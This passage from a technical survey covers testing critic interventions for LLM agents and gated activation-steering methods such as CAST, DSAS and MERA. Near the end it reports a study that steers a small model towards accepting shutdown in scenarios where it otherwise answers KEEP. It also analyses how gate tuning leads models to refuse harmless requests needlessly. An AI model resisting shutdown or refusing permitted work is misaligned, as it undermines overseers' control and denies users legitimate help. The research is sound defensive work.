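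The paper's rule of thumb, to avoid mid-run intervention when $d/r$ exceeds 1, also needs care. If $r$ and $d$ are rates, a ratio above 1 means only that break-even is above 50%. The ratio was 4.7 in the ALFWorld pilot, where the critic produced a net gain. Elsewhere the paper uses "$d/r < 1$" to mean that recoveries outnumber disruptions, which makes it a ratio of counts. In the pilot, that ratio was 9/16. The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA do not settle which meaning applies. The Qwen agent had 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would be a net gain, but its success rate fell on both benchmarks. MiniMax-M2.1 had 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, but the paper reports a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1.

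A pilot of 50 paired tasks is still useful for detecting large losses. Suppose an intervention changes the outcome on 36% of tasks and causes a net loss of 26 points, as large as MiniMax-M2.1's on HotPotQA. Fifty pairs would typically put the estimate more than three standard errors below zero. A tester needs many more pairs to confirm a modest gain. If one outcome in six changes, as in the ALFWorld pilot, it takes about 470 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.7 points at one-sided 95% confidence.

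*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with borderline cases in a much larger test, on a robot-control model whose simulated arm sometimes stalls. When a monitor detects a stall, a small trained network moves the arm for 40 steps and then hands back control. Over 972 pairs of runs per task, this raised the success rate by 13.5 points on a task with a hammer and had no detectable effect on three others. Estimates from the first 324 pairs correctly placed the hammer task above break-even. They placed another task clearly below it, but with all 972 pairs that task was almost exactly at break-even. Predicting the net effect on the remaining data from rates in the first third gave errors ranging from −7.9 to +2.3 points.

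On the hammer task, a plain rerun of the baseline turned 43.2% of failures into successes, compared with 63.5% for the corrector, so most of the corrector's apparent recoveries would have happened anyway. Because reruns have no net effect on average, their recovery rate $r_0$ and disruption rate $d_0$ satisfy $d_0/(r_0+d_0) = p$, where $p$ is the baseline's failure rate. Rerun noise therefore moves the estimated break-even rate towards $p$, which makes the decision look closer than it is.

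### Critics that did help

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that recovery and disruption rates depend mainly on the agent, and that better failure prediction would help little. Later experiments support the claim about prediction more than the claim about the agent. The standard warning in their study told the agent that its action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider, without saying what was wrong. *RIPPLE* (2026) tested how much the content of a critique matters by restarting a coding agent from the same point and changing only the critique inserted there. Compared with no critique, a specific diagnosis with a suggested direction raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, while a generic critique of similar length and style raised it by 2.2. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2 points and broke more tests that had been passing.

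In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), naming the exact faulty parameter in an agent's tool call raised the recovery rate to 37.0% on familiar kinds of tool, a relative improvement of 54.8%. A recovery rate alone can't justify deployment, because specific advice may also disrupt more runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. The Qwen agent's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the baseline, while the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

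Training a critic can change its effect on the same agent from harmful to helpful. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, an untrained critic with 4 billion parameters lowered the success rate of an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B from 20.4% to 16.8% on 500 real software issues. A trained critic of the same size raised it to 34.8%. The best trained critics improved all six agents tested by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and every gain was statistically significant. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they come from the better of two critique frequencies for each agent.

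Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but these predicted failure no better than the small one, which they used in all the intervention experiments. Mei and colleagues tested a stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Sol, in Opera, and success rose by up to 15 points. One agent's success rate on a set of coding tasks rose from 75.3% to 79.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs with the critic. Since that agent failed 24.7% of the tasks without a critic, a critic helps it only if the critic's disruption rate is less than about a third of its recovery rate.

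Part of Opera's success came from withholding bad advice. A separate audit rejects a proposed correction if the visible evidence doesn't support it, and another checks whether a problem is resolved before the critic stops following it. Without these audits, the gain on a set of command-line tasks fell from 7.9 points to 2.6. But even a strong critic helps only if the agent can use its advice. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B failed every task in DeepSWE, a hard software benchmark, with or without a critic.

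*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved an agent on all four benchmarks tested. On a simulated shopping site, the average reward rose from 0.170 to 0.468. Some of the system's interventions carry little risk, because they ask the agent to replace an action that the environment can't execute. For other failures, such as loops and unsupported reasoning, the system gives advice based on earlier recoveries. To test this advice, the researchers copied the agent's state at 200 intervention points and continued each run with and without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

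When Sentry intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the reward on the shopping site fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. Ji and colleagues also tested four earlier intervention systems on the same benchmarks, and these did worse than the agent alone in 5 of 16 comparisons.

Detecting an error doesn't tell us whether a particular response will help. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this on ALFWorld by giving an agent outdated or missing observations and letting it look at its surroundings again. Over 106 tasks, looking again led to 17 recoveries and 10 disruptions when the observation was outdated, but 2 recoveries and 6 disruptions when it was correct.

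The researchers then trained a gate to predict whether an observation was faulty and whether the agent would succeed with another look and without one. On 300 new runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions. A gate that only detected faults, and acted about as often, made 6 recoveries and no disruptions. The one-point difference between the gates could be due to chance. The researchers had planted a fault in three quarters of the runs, and the first gate never acted on the others, so the gain would be smaller where such faults are rare.

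### Choosing between finished runs

An alternative to interrupting an agent is to let it finish several runs and choose the best. Vasudev and colleagues compared the most that each approach could achieve on HotPotQA, using a perfect gate with rollback for the first and a perfect judge that picks the better of two finished runs for the second.

| Agent model | Gain from perfect failure prediction | Gain from perfect choice between two runs |
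|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

The limits in the first column are for rollback, and a critic that supplies useful information could exceed them. The second column overstates what is available in practice, because real judges make mistakes. Choosing between runs by the critic's scores gained 1.5 points for GLM-4.7 but lost 2.6 for Qwen-3-8B. Those results depend on only 11 and 8 tasks, respectively, where the runs disagreed. A bad choice can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a tester should count disruptions for selection too.

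Better judges are possible for some tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a model to score finished coding runs without executing the code, and using these scores to choose among runs improved results on real software issues.

If the system can recognise failure at the end of a run, it can retry only the failures. Sheng and colleagues calculate that retrying failures on the hammer task would gain 19.9 points, compared with 13.5 for the trained corrector. They did not test this, and it would require resetting the scene before each retry. Selection and retries also require extra computation, and they are unsuitable when a run does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

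### Running the test

The tester should choose tasks from the domain where the intervention will run, and fix the intervention's settings and the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing any results. Each task needs at least two runs with the intervention off, to measure noise, and one with it on. All the runs should take place in the same period, because success rates can change between rounds. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the same 324 pairs in eleven rounds with identical code, the success rate without the intervention varied by 14.5 points.

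Copying the agent's state just before an intervention, then continuing with and without it, gives a more precise comparison than starting both runs from the beginning, because it removes random differences that arise earlier. Ji and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both do this. Tasks on which the intervention never acts still count in the total as no change in outcome, because without them the result would describe only the tasks that triggered the intervention.

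The test should also include a simple alternative, such as interrupting at random steps as often as the intervention does, because a complex intervention isn't worth deploying if a simple one does as well. In the robot study, a timer that moved the arm back to an earlier position gained 15.3 points on the hammer task, and the researchers detected no difference between it and the trained corrector.

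The results should give the counts of recoveries and disruptions, all three rates, and the net effect with its interval. If each task has several runs, the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, so that repeats don't count as independent evidence. The decision then depends on where the interval for the net effect lies relative to a safety margin, the smallest gain that would justify the intervention's cost and risk:

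- Deploy if the whole interval is above the margin.
- Drop the intervention if the whole interval is below the margin.
- If the interval includes the margin, collect more pairs, or restrict the intervention to the tasks or steps where it seems to help.

With a margin of one point, the ALFWorld pilot falls into the last group, because its interval runs from −1.8 to 11.2 points. The intervention should stay off until there is more data. Hedström and colleagues' steering method includes a calibration test that applies a similar rule automatically.

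A restricted version of the intervention needs its own test on new tasks. If a tester notices that most disruptions happen at step 0 and removes those interventions from the results, the remaining data will overstate how well the restriction works. The tester should also repeat the pilot whenever the agent's model changes, because the same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by 26 points but did not lower GLM-4.7's.

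## Steering that switches on when a detector fires

After a pilot has shown that a steering vector is worth deploying, the designer still needs a gate to keep it off most inputs. Most published gates are detectors that compare the model's activations with examples of an unwanted topic or behaviour, and turn steering on when the two are similar. The coarsest gates decide once per reply, and finer ones decide for each token or for each number within an activation.

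A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model's activation at some layer has only two numbers, which average (4, 3) for insulting text and (1, 4) for polite text. The steering vector is the polite average minus the insulting one, $v = (-3, 1)$. The gate receives three activations: (4, 3) from an insult, (3, 4) from a heated argument and (1.4, 4.8) from a recipe.

### One decision for the whole reply

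Later papers mostly compare their methods with Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the 2024 method that Lee and colleagues used on Hermes 2 Pro. CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

CAST needs two vectors for each layer. The behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model towards refusing. To find it, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations on those openings, subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The condition vector $c$ represents harmfulness. They found it by applying the same procedure to whole prompts, 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless.

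The gate then measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation $h$ and the projection of $h$ onto $c$, and steers if it passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$\cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} > \theta$$

In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function. With $c = (1, 0)$, the insult scores 0.8, the argument 0.6 and the recipe 0.28. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate fires only on the insult, whose activation moves to (1, 4). The other two activations don't change, because CAST is a hard gate that applies either the whole vector or none of it.

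A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the inequality. For Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a rule that steers when the similarity is below 0.048. This rule does not default to doing nothing. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude, so an activation unrelated to $c$ would trigger a refusal. Real prompts are not random, but an unusual one could easily fall below the threshold. A designer can avoid this by searching only among rules that steer when the similarity is above a threshold.

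The search keeps whichever combination gives the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that trigger the gate, $FP$ is the number of harmless prompts that trigger it, and $FN$ is the number of harmful prompts that don't. The formula omits harmless prompts that don't trigger the gate, although they make up most of the traffic in ordinary use.

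Maximising F1 also favours steering some prompts that are more likely harmless than harmful. F1 is twice the number of harmful prompts that trigger the gate, divided by the number of harmful prompts plus the number of prompts that trigger the gate. If the gate fires on one more prompt, which is harmful with probability $q$, the numerator grows by $2q$ on average and the denominator by 1. This raises F1 whenever $q$ is more than half the current score, and since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold is never above 50%. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tuned CAST to detect toxic text, the best F1 was about 0.73, which corresponds to firing whenever the probability of toxicity is above about 36%.

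That probability applies to the tuning set. If half of that set was toxic but only 1% of live inputs are, an input at the same threshold has about a 0.6% chance of being toxic. In the Hermes 2 Pro results, the gated vector added 64 points of refusals on harmful requests and 1.4 points on harmless ones, so it adds more correct refusals than wrong ones only if more than about 2.1% of requests are harmful. A designer may accept a worse ratio, because complying with a harmful request can do much more damage than a needless refusal, but F1 tuning sets that trade-off without anyone choosing it.

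Lee and colleagues ran the same 950 test prompts with and without the gate, keeping the refusal vector, its layers and its strength fixed, so the difference between the two conditions is due to the gate. With the gate, refusals of harmless requests rose by between 0.2 and 6.6 points over the unsteered model across seven models. The test was fairly easy, though. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on the benchmark that also supplied the harmful test prompts. The harmless prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions, so we can learn little from the results about harmless questions on dangerous subjects. The scoring also counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so it would include a compliant answer with a warning attached.

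The same method can also make intervention the default. By reversing the detector's inequality, Lee and colleagues made models refuse requests on every subject except one, such as health. The models also refused kinds of request that were absent from training, such as gambling and malware. An operator may want this from a specialised assistant, but the intervention then acts on every input that the detector doesn't recognise.

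### A strength for every token

CAST checks the prompt once, so it can't respond to a reply that turns toxic halfway through. DSAS, the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, sets the strength separately for each token at each layer:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

$T$ is the steering method the designer already uses, and $g$ is a logistic probe whose output lies between 0 and 1. If $T$ adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, the formula reduces to $h + g(h)\,\alpha v$.

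In the toxicity experiments, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. They used the average activation of each sentence because the toxic words were not labelled. With so few sentences and so many numbers per activation, a probe could separate the two sets by coincidence, so the researchers first compressed the activations to five principal components. The probes classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments correctly.

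With $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -6$, the gate is 0.88 for the insult, 0.50 for the argument and 0.04 for the recipe. The argument, which CAST did not steer, moves by half the steering vector. The recipe moves from (1.4, 4.8) to (1.28, 4.84).

### Why a soft gate never quite does nothing

The recipe changed because the logistic function approaches zero without reaching it. Strictly speaking, a logistic gate acts on every token of every input, so its action rate is 100%. Each shift may be tiny, but shifts occur at every steered layer, and later layers compute their activations from the altered ones.

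Raising the overall strength magnifies small gate values. DSAS works best with a strength above 1 because its steering vector comes from sentence averages, which lie closer together than individual toxic and non-toxic tokens do. For Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimated that the right strength was 2.84. At that strength, a gate value of 0.04 would apply about 11% of the original vector to a recipe.

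A shift that small usually leaves the most probable next token unchanged, but when it does change one token, the rest of the text can change too. In the demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, one neutral prompt began a story about an old man in a forest. The unmodified model gave him two sons. Under DSAS, he had many children with two of the steering methods and many friends with the third. These changes are harmless, and random sampling could explain some of them, but they mean a tester has to run both versions on inputs with low gate values. A hard gate would let the tester reuse the baseline's answers for those inputs.

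A probe that has learned nothing is a bigger problem. Its output stays near 0.5, so the intervention steers everything at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the training activations, and regard it as a safe fallback because the result is no worse than ordinary steering at a lower setting. That is true if the alternative is to steer all the time, but a broken detector should result in no steering if the alternative is the unmodified model.

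DSAS can optionally skip any layer whose probe falls below a chosen cross-validation accuracy. The researchers set this cutoff at 75% for the banana demonstration and an image-generation experiment, but at zero for the toxicity tests, so no layer was skipped there. They also tried multiplying the gate by $\max(0,\, 2A - 1)$, where $A$ is the probe's accuracy. This factor is 0 for a probe at chance, 0.5 for one at 75% and 1 for a perfect one. It gave about the same trade-off as the chosen cutoffs and doesn't require choosing one.

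Neither safeguard fully closes the gate for a harmless token at a layer with a good probe. One version of DSAS can, because it replaces the logistic function with a ReLU, which is exactly zero for all negative inputs. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this version cut toxic output from 29.39% to 12.89%, while MMLU accuracy went from 74.19% to 74.16%. A designer who prefers the logistic probe could instead set the gate to zero whenever its value falls below a small threshold.

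### How DSAS compares with other gates

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST, with MERA (the method of Hedström and colleagues, which sizes each correction to a predicted error) and with AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer has no separate gate. In outline it computes

$$h' = h + \lambda M P h$$

where $P$ removes every direction that harmless training activations occupy, and $M$ turns whatever remains into a push towards refusing. An activation made up only of those harmless directions gives $Ph = 0$ and therefore no shift at all.

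For each method, the table gives the lowest percentage of toxic output achieved within the researchers' limits on perplexity (5%) and MMLU accuracy (3%).

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| Mean-difference vector, always on | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
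| Mean-difference vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

The last two rows best isolate the gate's effect because both use the same kind of vector, while the other rows differ in the correction as well as the gate. The gate reduced toxicity by a further 23% to 37% with similar side effects. AlphaSteer was also at a disadvantage, because its matrix has millions of entries for an activation of typical size and the experiments used only a few dozen training sentences. It might do better with more data.

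The table doesn't show how much of those limits each method used. On Gemma 2, CAST removed only a quarter of the toxic output, but it barely changed the model otherwise. MMLU accuracy was 53.07%, against 53.08% for the unmodified model, and perplexity rose from 14.81 to 14.83. The mean-difference vector with DSAS lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.78%. Someone whose priority is keeping unrelated answers the same could reasonably prefer CAST here.

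### Choosing which neurons to steer

When their gates open, CAST and DSAS change every number in the activation. *GAPS* calls these numbers neurons and adds two gates that select which ones to change.

The separability gate runs once, before deployment. For each neuron it computes an AUROC, the chance that a random unwanted example has a higher activation than a random desired one. With $N_s$ unwanted and $N_t$ desired examples, the estimate for a neuron that carries no information varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

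$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_s + N_t + 1}{12\,N_s N_t}}$$

The gate keeps a neuron only if its AUROC is more than $7\sigma_0$ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, the limits are about 0.46 and 0.54. With only 32 of each, as in the DSAS experiments, $7\sigma_0$ is 0.51, so even a neuron that separated the two kinds perfectly would fail, and the intervention would never act. That is a good response to too little data if the default is to do nothing.

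The posterior gate runs at every token. It models each neuron's activation with two bell curves, one fitted to unwanted examples and one to desired examples, and steers the neuron only if the unwanted curve fits the current value better. If $m_{\text{sep}}$ and $m_{\text{post}}$ are lists of zeros and ones from the two gates, the full update is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m_{\text{sep}} \odot m_{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

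where $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron and $g$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS.

In the example, the curves have equal width, so they meet halfway between the averages. The first neuron's activation counts as insulting above 2.5, and the second's counts as insulting below 3.5. The insult meets both conditions, the argument meets only the first, and the recipe meets neither.

| Gate | Insult (4, 3) | Argument (3, 4) | Recipe (1.4, 4.8) |
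|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (1.4, 4.8) |
| DSAS | (1.36, 3.88) | (1.5, 4.5) | (1.28, 4.84) |
| DSAS with GAPS | (1.36, 3.88) | (1.5, 4) | (1.4, 4.8) |

GAPS leaves the recipe unchanged, but this would rarely happen in a real model with thousands of neurons. For a neuron that barely qualifies, with an AUROC of 0.61, about 42% of desired examples still fall on the unwanted side if its two curves have equal width. Some neurons would therefore pass the posterior gate at almost every token. GAPS makes the intervention smaller, but whether it does nothing still depends on $g$.

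The posterior gate also assumes that unwanted and desired text are equally common. *GAPS* suggests a lower prior probability for settings where most text is benign, but a single neuron may provide too little evidence for that to work well. With a prior of 1%, the unwanted curve has to fit 99 times better than the desired one. If the curves in the example have a standard deviation of 1, the first neuron then needs an activation above 4.03, which is higher than the average insult produces. A designer would do better to put the prior into $g$, which combines evidence from all the neurons.

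In the main experiment, Gemma-3 4B continued 500 toxic prompts ten times each. Without steering, 6.52% of the continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%, or 24 of 5,000 continuations. Both are the lowest figures within the same limits of 5% and 3%, except that the 3% limit here applies to the average probability of the correct MMLU answer instead of accuracy. With DSAS and GAPS, that probability fell from 0.586 to 0.569, a drop close to the 3% limit.

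Every gate used the same steering vector, layer and budget, but the strength varied. DSAS steered only one layer here, so its 3.52% doesn't show how well it works across many layers. The researchers also chose the factor of 7 in this same setting, although factors from 5 to 9 all gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. On Qwen-3 1.7B the improvement was smaller, from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32% with both new gates. The posterior gate alone did better, at 1.86%.

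### Steering a fixed share of tokens

Gates that fire more often usually have larger effects, which makes it hard to tell whether one gate selects better tokens to steer than another. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) adjusted every gate to steer the same share of tokens. They also kept the steering vector, layer, strength and decoding settings the same, so only the choice of tokens varied.

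Their simpler gate measures how far each activation points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the example activations score −2.8, −1.6 and 0.2. With a budget of one token in three, the gate steers only the insult, and with a budget of two, it also steers the argument.

A trajectory gate, called CLABS, also takes earlier tokens into account. It computes the shortfall $e_t$ between a target level of alignment and the current one, then keeps a running average $\bar e_t$ of recent shortfalls. At the settings used in the main experiments, the probability of steering a token is

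$$p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$$

with $p_t$ limited to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers adjusted $p_0$ until the gate met its budget. A text that keeps drifting away from the target should therefore receive more steering than one with a brief lapse.

At these settings the memory has a modest effect. A steady shortfall of $e$ eventually raises the steering probability by $1.2e$. If the shortfall switches sign at every token, the response is still about $1.02e$ each time. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this feedback is stable under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that alignment responds linearly to steering.

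They tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. When they steered the fewest tokens, choosing them with either new gate changed the text two to three times as much as choosing random tokens or the tokens where the model was least certain. Steering about half of the tokens with CLABS produced around 90% of the emotional shift from steering all of them.

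Another test applied the toxicity vector while Gemma answered 200 general instructions. With half of the tokens steered, a judge model preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one 57.1% of the time for the simpler gate and 56.2% for CLABS. It preferred the steered answer 50.1% of the time when the tokens were chosen at random and 43.2% when every token was steered. Choosing the right tokens clearly matters, but the evidence that memory improves the choice is weaker.

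A token budget is useful for comparing gates, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to do nothing. The calibration makes the gate fire at a chosen rate whether or not the prompts need steering. Since the rate applies to tokens, even a small budget changes nearly every reply. A designer could add a prompt-level gate before it to exclude unrelated inputs. CLABS also decides randomly whether to steer, according to $p_t$, which adds to the variation between runs.

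### Steering when the model drifts towards an error

MAGS, the method in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026), looks for signs that a model's reasoning is going wrong, whereas the gates so far look for a subject or a tone. MAGS monitors a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

To train the detector, the researchers sampled up to eight solutions to each problem and kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head, they subtracted the average activation in right solutions from the average in wrong ones. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes most of what depends on the subject. The main directions among these differences form the rows of a matrix $B$. During generation, the gate measures how far the head's output $a_t$ has moved in those directions from $\mu_c$, its average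 over correct solutions:

$$d_t = \|B(a_t - \mu_c)\|^2$$

If $d_t$ exceeds a threshold, MAGS subtracts $\alpha B^{\top}B(a_t - \mu_c)$ from the output. With $\alpha = 1$, this removes all movement in the error directions and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Suppose the average for correct solutions is (1, 4) and the error direction is the first coordinate. The example activations then score 9, 4 and 0.16, so a threshold of 6 would change only (4, 3), moving it to (1, 3).

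The threshold is a percentile of the scores on tokens from correct solutions. This is closer to a do-nothing rule than F1 tuning is, because the designer directly chooses how often the gate fires on correct work. But that rate is again per token, so even a threshold at the 99th percentile would leave few long solutions untouched.

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, MAGS raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0% and a Gemma 4 model's from 61.4% to 64.8%. On easier school problems, Llama improved only from 86.0% to 86.7%. The clearest sign that a gate may help came from a coding test, where Gemma scored 56.0% without intervention, 60.4% with MAGS, and between 43.3% and 51.8% with three methods that intervened throughout.

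The gains are uncertain. The 95% intervals for Llama on MATH-500 overlap, at 42.8% to 51.6% without MAGS and 48.6% to 57.4% with it. The 53.0% result with MAGS was also the best of six settings tried on that benchmark, four of which gave between 49.2% and 50.2%. Every method was tested on the same models and questions, but the methods differed in their corrections as well as their gates, so the results don't isolate the gate's contribution. Counts of recoveries and disruptions would show whether MAGS leaves correct solutions alone.

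### Testing the intervention before accepting it

A gate can also try the intervention and keep the original output if the result is unsatisfactory. Davaripour (2026) tested such a rule in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. The model read invented scenarios and chose between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running.

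A classifier first estimates whether the scenario involves a shutdown. If the estimate is below 0.45, or if the model already answers STOP, the rule does nothing. Otherwise it tries five strengths from 0.01 to 0.20, in increasing order, and accepts the first one that changes the answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP, and leaves enough probability on the two valid answers. The last two conditions are meant to exclude switches that happen only because steering has disrupted the model's output. If no strength passes, the rule leaves the original answer unchanged.

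Suppose the heated argument in the example corresponds to KEEP, and the answer changes once the first number falls below 2.75. Adding 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 of $v$ lowers that number from 3 to 2.97, 2.94, 2.85, 2.70 or 2.40, respectively. The rule accepts 0.10 because it is the smallest of these strengths that changes the answer. The insult starts at 4 and reaches only 3.4 at the largest strength, so the rule makes no change. A minimum-step rule like this corrects cases that are close to the desired answer and leaves those furthest from it uncorrected.

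Davaripour used 240 training scenarios to choose the rule from 160 candidates, then froze it along with the classifier, the steering direction and the layer. The final test had 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 controls, each presented with the answers in both orders. The classifier detected 72 of the shutdown scenarios, but steering changed KEEP to STOP in only two, and each time in only one answer order.

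No answer changed in the control scenarios, although the classifier wrongly flagged eight of them. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. The controls have no KEEP or STOP answer, so a rule that accepts only a change from KEEP to STOP may have had little chance to alter them. Davaripour also points out that the rule gets several attempts at each scenario, so a fair comparison would give another method the same number.

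The idea is appealing for a do-nothing default because a failed attempt wastes only computation. It works here because the benchmark specifies which answer is STOP. For open-ended text, the designer would need another way to judge whether the steered output is better.

### What a detector does not measure

All of these gates begin by detecting a topic or behaviour, and none estimates whether acting on a particular input will produce a better result than leaving it alone. MAGS comes closer than most because it learns from right and wrong solutions, but its score measures how much the model's activations resemble those in wrong solutions, not whether the correction would repair them. Davaripour's rule checks that the answer changes and treats that change as an improvement.

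Lee and colleagues report that Qwen 1.5 32B refused 80.67% of harmful requests without steering. A perfect detector of harmful requests would therefore fire mostly on requests the model would refuse anyway, where steering can't help and might do damage. Danube 3 Chat refused 46.22% of harmful requests on its own and 77.11% with the refusal vector always on. Nearly a quarter of harmful requests got through even with constant steering, and a more accurate detector would not have stopped them.

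## Steering only as far as a predicted error requires

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), the method of Hedström and colleagues, steers only when a probe predicts a high error, and only on tasks where a calibration test shows that steering helps.

The experiments use questions with a fixed set of allowed answers, such as "spam" or "ham" (an ordinary message). The error on a question is one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, after rescaling the probabilities of the allowed answers to sum to one. If the right answer is "ham" and its rescaled probability is 0.3, the error is 0.7. At each layer, a linear probe learns to predict this error from the activation $h$ at the token where the model gives its answer. Its prediction is $w \cdot h$, the sum of the numbers in $h$ weighted by $w$.

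### The smallest sufficient shift

Let $\alpha$ be the highest predicted error that the designer will leave alone. If the prediction is at or below $\alpha$, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, MERA adds the shortest vector $v$ that satisfies

$$w \cdot (h + v) \le \alpha$$

Only the part of $v$ that lies along $w$ affects the prediction. Anything at right angles to $w$ makes the shift longer for no benefit, so the shortest $v$ is some multiple $\lambda$ of $w$. Going below the threshold would also make the shift longer than necessary, so the new prediction should equal $\alpha$ exactly:

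$$w \cdot h + \lambda \|w\|^2 = \alpha$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives the rule in the paper's Equation 6:

$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \cdot h \le \alpha \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w & \text{if } w \cdot h > \alpha \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the threshold is 0.4 and $\|w\|^2$ is 0.25. Then $\lambda$ = (0.4 − 0.7) / 0.25 = −1.2, and the new prediction is 0.7 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.4. Since $w$ has length 0.5, the activation moves by 0.6. If the prediction were 0.5, the shift would be a third as large, and if it were 0.3, there would be no shift.

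Equation 7 in the paper restates MERA's multiplier as the larger of zero and $(\alpha - w \cdot h)/\|w\|^2$, but it should be the smaller. Because of this sign error, the multiplier in the example is zero for the prediction of 0.7, so the activation that needs correcting is unchanged. For the prediction of 0.3, the multiplier is +0.4, which pushes a good activation towards error until the prediction reaches 0.4.

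The same derivation works for a logistic probe with log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, in place of probabilities. Lowering a prediction from 0.7 to 0.4 then means moving the log-odds from 0.85 to −0.41. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a minimal shift of this kind but sets the target probability to 0.0001 or 0.9999. Even a minimal shift is large with targets this extreme, since going from 0.7 to 0.0001 takes a shift about eight times as long as going to 0.4, and few activations are likely to meet such a target already. *RAPTOR* also has an option to skip layers whose probe does badly on validation data, which MERA could adopt.

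MERA applies its formula at every layer and every token, including the prompt tokens. For a 16-layer model reading a 100-token prompt, that means 1,600 predictions, and MERA leaves the activations unchanged only if all of them are at or below the threshold. Hedström and colleagues found that steering everywhere raised accuracy more than steering only the generated tokens or only the best layer. But each shift changes the activations that later layers receive, so even if every shift is minimal, their combined effect on the output may not be.

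### When calibration switches steering off

Lowering a predicted error doesn't necessarily lower the real one, because the probe may have learned something that accompanies errors without causing them. MERA therefore tries ten candidate thresholds on a calibration set and measures how much each one changes the model's accuracy. A candidate is valid only if its gain exceeds

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

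where $K$ is the number of candidates, $N$ the number of calibration examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a false result. The designer can also require a minimum gain on top of this margin, which Hedström and colleagues set to zero. MERA uses the valid candidate with the largest gain, and if no candidate is valid it leaves the model alone for the whole task.

With ten candidates, 250 examples and a 1% error level, the margin is

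$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2000}{500}} \approx 0.123$$

or 12.3 points of accuracy, so steering has to produce at least 31 more right answers out of 250. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value. The inequality needs to know only the range that each measurement can take. Including $K$ in the formula allows for the fact that ten candidates have ten chances to pass by luck.

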